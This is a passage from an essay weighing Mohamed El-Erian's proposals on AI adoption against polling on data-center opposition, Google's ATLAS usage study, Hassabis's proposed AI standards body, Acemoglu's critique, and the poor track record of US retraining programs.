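Voters' objections to data centers are mostly about resources and daily life. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed a local data center in March 2026, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear plant. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Another 22 percent mentioned quality of life, 20 percent living costs, 16 percent pollution, 14 percent negative views of AI and 14 percent economic effects (The Washington Times, 2026). Some people in the last two groups may fear losing work to AI, but that was not a leading complaint.

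Attitudes have hardened since January. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compared two surveys by the Pew Research Center:

| Share of US adults who call data centers mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
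| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

The question about jobs concerns the local effects of a data center, not the effects of AI on office work. In Gallup's survey, 55 percent of supporters gave job opportunities as a reason to build.

These answers fit the costs El-Erian described in September better than his warning about jobless growth. Electricity bills were also prominent in the campaign. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people on their doorsteps raised utility bills and data centers "almost every time".

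Even so, bills can't explain most of the opposition. Gallup found that 73 percent of people who worried about the cost and availability of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65 percent of those who didn't. Concern for the environment made a much bigger difference. Of the people who worried about it, 78 percent were opposed, compared with 52 percent of the rest. Opposition also didn't vary meaningfully with income, though it might have if the burden on poorer households were the main cause.

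The votes are weaker evidence of anger over jobs, because a zoning rule can keep a data center out of town but can't make an insurance company hire graduates. In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question didn't separate the two, so the poll doesn't settle the matter either.

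## What he wants workers, companies and governments to do

El-Erian wants to respond to the backlash by making AI useful to more people before opposition hardens. He says workers, employers, governments and AI companies should all help, and he has pressed the United States in particular to adopt a policy for spreading the technology.

### Working on AI and working with AI

In his article of 7 November 2025, El-Erian called advances in working on AI "breathtaking" but thought people were neglecting how to work with it. According to Jain, he wanted individuals to get better at using AI, and companies to use it to enhance their workers as well as displace them. He also wanted governments to agree on basic standards and regulations, and the leading AI firms to do more to stop bad actors from weaponizing the technology. He called all this a "critical joint responsibility".

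In One Decision's podcast interview *Will AI Upend The Global Economy?* (2025), El-Erian said that even if AI stopped improving that day, good adoption alone would raise productivity widely. His example was an African village where the clinic gains world-class medical advice and the school gets a teaching agent that adapts to each pupil. The village would first need electricity and an internet connection.

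AI has improved a great deal since then, which strengthens his case for its gains. But it also makes his advice to workers less reliable, because a newer model may do by itself a task that a worker has just learned to do with AI.

Workers also have the least control over the outcome, because their employers decide what to do with the time AI saves. So for jobs, most of El-Erian's program depends on what he asks of companies.

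### A policy for adoption

The same month, El-Erian complained at a Yahoo Finance event that the United States, unlike China and the United Arab Emirates, had no comprehensive policy for diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will ‘end in tears’*, also reported that he worried companies saw AI as a "cost minimizer" when its real potential was as a "productivity enabler".

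He also expected good diffusion of AI to help the Federal Reserve. An economy that can produce more can absorb more spending before prices rise, so interest rates could be lower than they would otherwise be. That would ease the trilemma he had described that autumn.

El-Erian's September 2026 essay, which Arab News published as *AI's market path will get bumpier*, drew on a Google study to argue that AI's diffusion had been very broad but rather shallow. Iscenko and Strand (2026) introduced the study, ATLAS, that July in *Understanding the AI economy*. Google's researchers sorted 15 million anonymized interactions with its AI products by occupation and task. They found people using AI in 68 percent of occupations, which together account for 90 percent of US employment. But in a typical job, people used it for only about 21 percent of tasks.

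AI saves more time when people use it for more of their tasks. As a rough calculation, suppose all the tasks in a job take equally long and AI cuts the time for each task they use it for by a fifth. Using it for 21 percent of tasks saves about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, or an hour and 40 minutes. Using it for 60 percent would save 12 percent, or nearly five hours.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*, Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, thinks the biggest gains will come from redesigning how work gets done rather than from adding AI to existing routines. This fits El-Erian's complaint about shallow use of AI.

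ATLAS probably understates how deeply AI is already used. More than 86 percent of the interactions took place outside work, and the data leave out Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and agentic coding, in which AI writes and tests software with little supervision. Companies are likely to use products like these to build AI into their operations. Fewer than 10 percent of the work interactions fully automated a task, but Anthropic had found more automation in its own data, according to Axios' *Google* (2026).

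Two members of the ATLAS team, Manyika and the Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas, also wrote the essay *AI Is a Choice* with El-Erian. Google sells AI and benefits if governments conclude that people should use more of it, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Partnerships and the Hassabis proposal

El-Erian wrote in September that AI industry leaders wanted policymakers to do more to help adoption and limit collateral damage. He thought this would take "agile public-private partnerships" and cited a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as an example.

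Hassabis wants a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The securities industry pays for FINRA, which polices Wall Street firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of 2026.

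The idea drew praise from people who seldom agree, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating AI (Fortune, 2026).

But the proposal has little to do with jobs. The dangers Hassabis listed, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, were cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats, and loss of control over AI systems. A body that tests models for these could do what El-Erian asked of governments and AI firms in November 2025. It would have no say over whether a bank stops hiring graduates, and his essay doesn't suggest another body that would.

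Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, objects to leaving such decisions to experts. He argued in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. An industry-funded regulator falls short of that, even with a federal agency overseeing it.

### Would faster adoption cost more jobs?

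El-Erian wants AI to spread faster and deeper, but he also fears growth without hiring. If employers mostly use AI to cut staff, a policy that succeeds in spreading it would cause the outcome he warns about.

El-Erian implies that the effect on jobs depends on how firms use the technology. When a One Decision host suggested that AI would eliminate many jobs, he replied that this "need not happen" if companies saw that AI was also about "enabling labor" and if retraining went well. Iscenko and Strand found that most work use was collaborative, which is somewhat encouraging, but this describes how people use the software and doesn't show what happens to payrolls.

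El-Erian treats the problem largely as one of mindset, and sometimes it may be. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, each costing $60,000 a year, and AI raises their output by a quarter. The insurer could now settle the same claims with 80 people and save $1.2 million. It could also keep all 100, but that wouldn't give it more claims to settle. A software company with a long list of unbuilt products might earn far more than $1.2 million by keeping everyone. Both firms would be choosing sensibly. Persuasion helps when managers have overlooked a profitable way to use their staff, but it won't do much to protect the claims handlers' jobs.

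Acemoglu thinks the problem starts earlier, with the companies that build AI. He called their focus on artificial general intelligence "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). On this view, employers who want AI to enhance labor have to choose from products that developers designed to replace it, so governments have to use policy to redirect the developers.

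Markets may not correct this themselves, Acemoglu (2026) argued in slides for the World Bank, because technology is full of externalities, meaning harms and benefits to people outside the decision. For example, a firm that trains a graduate pays the whole cost, but a rival may hire her away three years later. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, and AI that can do junior work makes that cheaper.

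Taxes also encourage employers to replace workers with machines. Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel Prize with Acemoglu, told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that the US tax code is "a bit too favorable to machines relative to people" and suggested lowering the payroll tax. An employer who pays a $50,000 salary also owes 7.65 percent in payroll tax, which brings the cost to $53,825. If software could do the same work for $52,000, the employer would save money by buying it, even though the worker's salary is lower. A tax cut, unlike an appeal to mindset, would change that decision.

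Competition also discourages voluntary restraint. Anthropic said in a policy paper that if disruption happens faster than the economy can adapt, it would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement. It wants them to cover every firm in a field, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others. El-Erian's appeal to companies has the same weakness wherever replacing people is cheaper.

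Acemoglu has the stronger case for firms like the insurer, where cutting jobs is the profitable choice. It is less clear whether governments can identify the right direction for AI and steer developers toward it. Lowering a tax on hiring is an easier first step because nobody has to predict which inventions will turn out well.

### Retraining, income support and taxes

El-Erian is not very specific about what workers, companies or governments should do. In the podcast he called for "retooling, retraining your labor" without saying who should pay, which workers should come first or what they should learn. The September essay doesn't mention retraining, income support or taxes.

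When the podcast's hosts asked about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, he said it was "certainly the time to talk about it" but did not endorse one. He worried about benefits that leave people better off not working, though he thought the greater danger in the United States was a safety net with "big holes in it".

Others have examined the policy options in more detail than El-Erian. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) worked through scenarios for the federal debt, support for laid-off workers and the taxation and ownership of capital. Brookings sorted possible measures into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" for people who lose income, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. Nearly all of El-Erian's proposals are mild steers.

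El-Erian mentions retraining more than any other remedy, but its record in the United States is poor. Julian Jacobs, a Google DeepMind policy researcher, reviewed that record in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* and found that evaluations of public programs had generally not shown a statistically significant benefit for employment or earnings. A ten-year evaluation of the main federal program, published in 2019, found that intensive one-to-one career counseling helped people find work and earn more, but the training itself did not.

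Trade Adjustment Assistance, which retrains people who lose their jobs to imports or outsourcing, may have hurt its participants. A 2012 evaluation found that they were less likely to have a job in the first two years after being laid off than similar workers who stayed out of the program. After four years, they still earned slightly less. One possible reason is that people in class aren't applying for jobs. But the comparison is imperfect, because those who sign up may differ from those who don't in ways researchers can't measure.

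About 70 percent of participants in the current federal program have jobs six months after they finish, but without a comparison group it's impossible to tell how many would have found work anyway. About 40 percent of participants train for low-wage support roles. Nursing assistant is one of the most common, and it pays less than $25,000 a year.

The program is also small. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey estimate in *Workforce in motion* (2026) that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need new kinds of work over the next decade. Only one in seven could move with little or no retraining, which leaves about 9.4 million who need more. By Jacobs' figures, the government gives about 200,000 people a year training vouchers worth some $2,500 each, a rate that would reach 2 million people in ten years. Vouchers for all 9.4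 million would cost about $24 billion, roughly a year of federal spending on Pell Grants for undergraduates. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of evidence that the training works.

This record counts only partly against El-Erian, because the evaluations cover public programs for people who are mostly out of work, while he mainly asks companies to retrain people they already employ. An employer knows which skills it needs and has a job for the worker afterward. But retraining employees doesn't help graduates who haven't been hired because of front-running, and they show the clearest signs of harm so far.

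### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three other researchers published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the number soon grew to nearly 2,000. El-Erian's co-author Spence, who signed the statement, called for an "all hands on deck" approach to steering AI in beneficial directions.

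The statement calls for AI that "complements humans", which is close to the labor enhancement El-Erian wants, and it is no more specific than he is about how to achieve it. Axios attributed the statement's broad support to its short, vague text.

El-Erian and the signatories differ over what governments should prepare for. The signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could displace workers on a large scale. El-Erian's proposals are mostly about getting more out of existing AI, and his faith in retraining depends on there being enough work left for people to retrain for. If AI can eventually learn the new jobs as quickly as people do, a good adoption policy won't be enough, and the questions about income and ownership that he has only touched on will matter much more.

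John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought policymakers who followed the statement would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to direct the development of the steam engine. His objection is weaker against El-Erian, who mostly wants governments to help people use AI and leaves its design to the companies, than against Acemoglu, who wants to change what they build.
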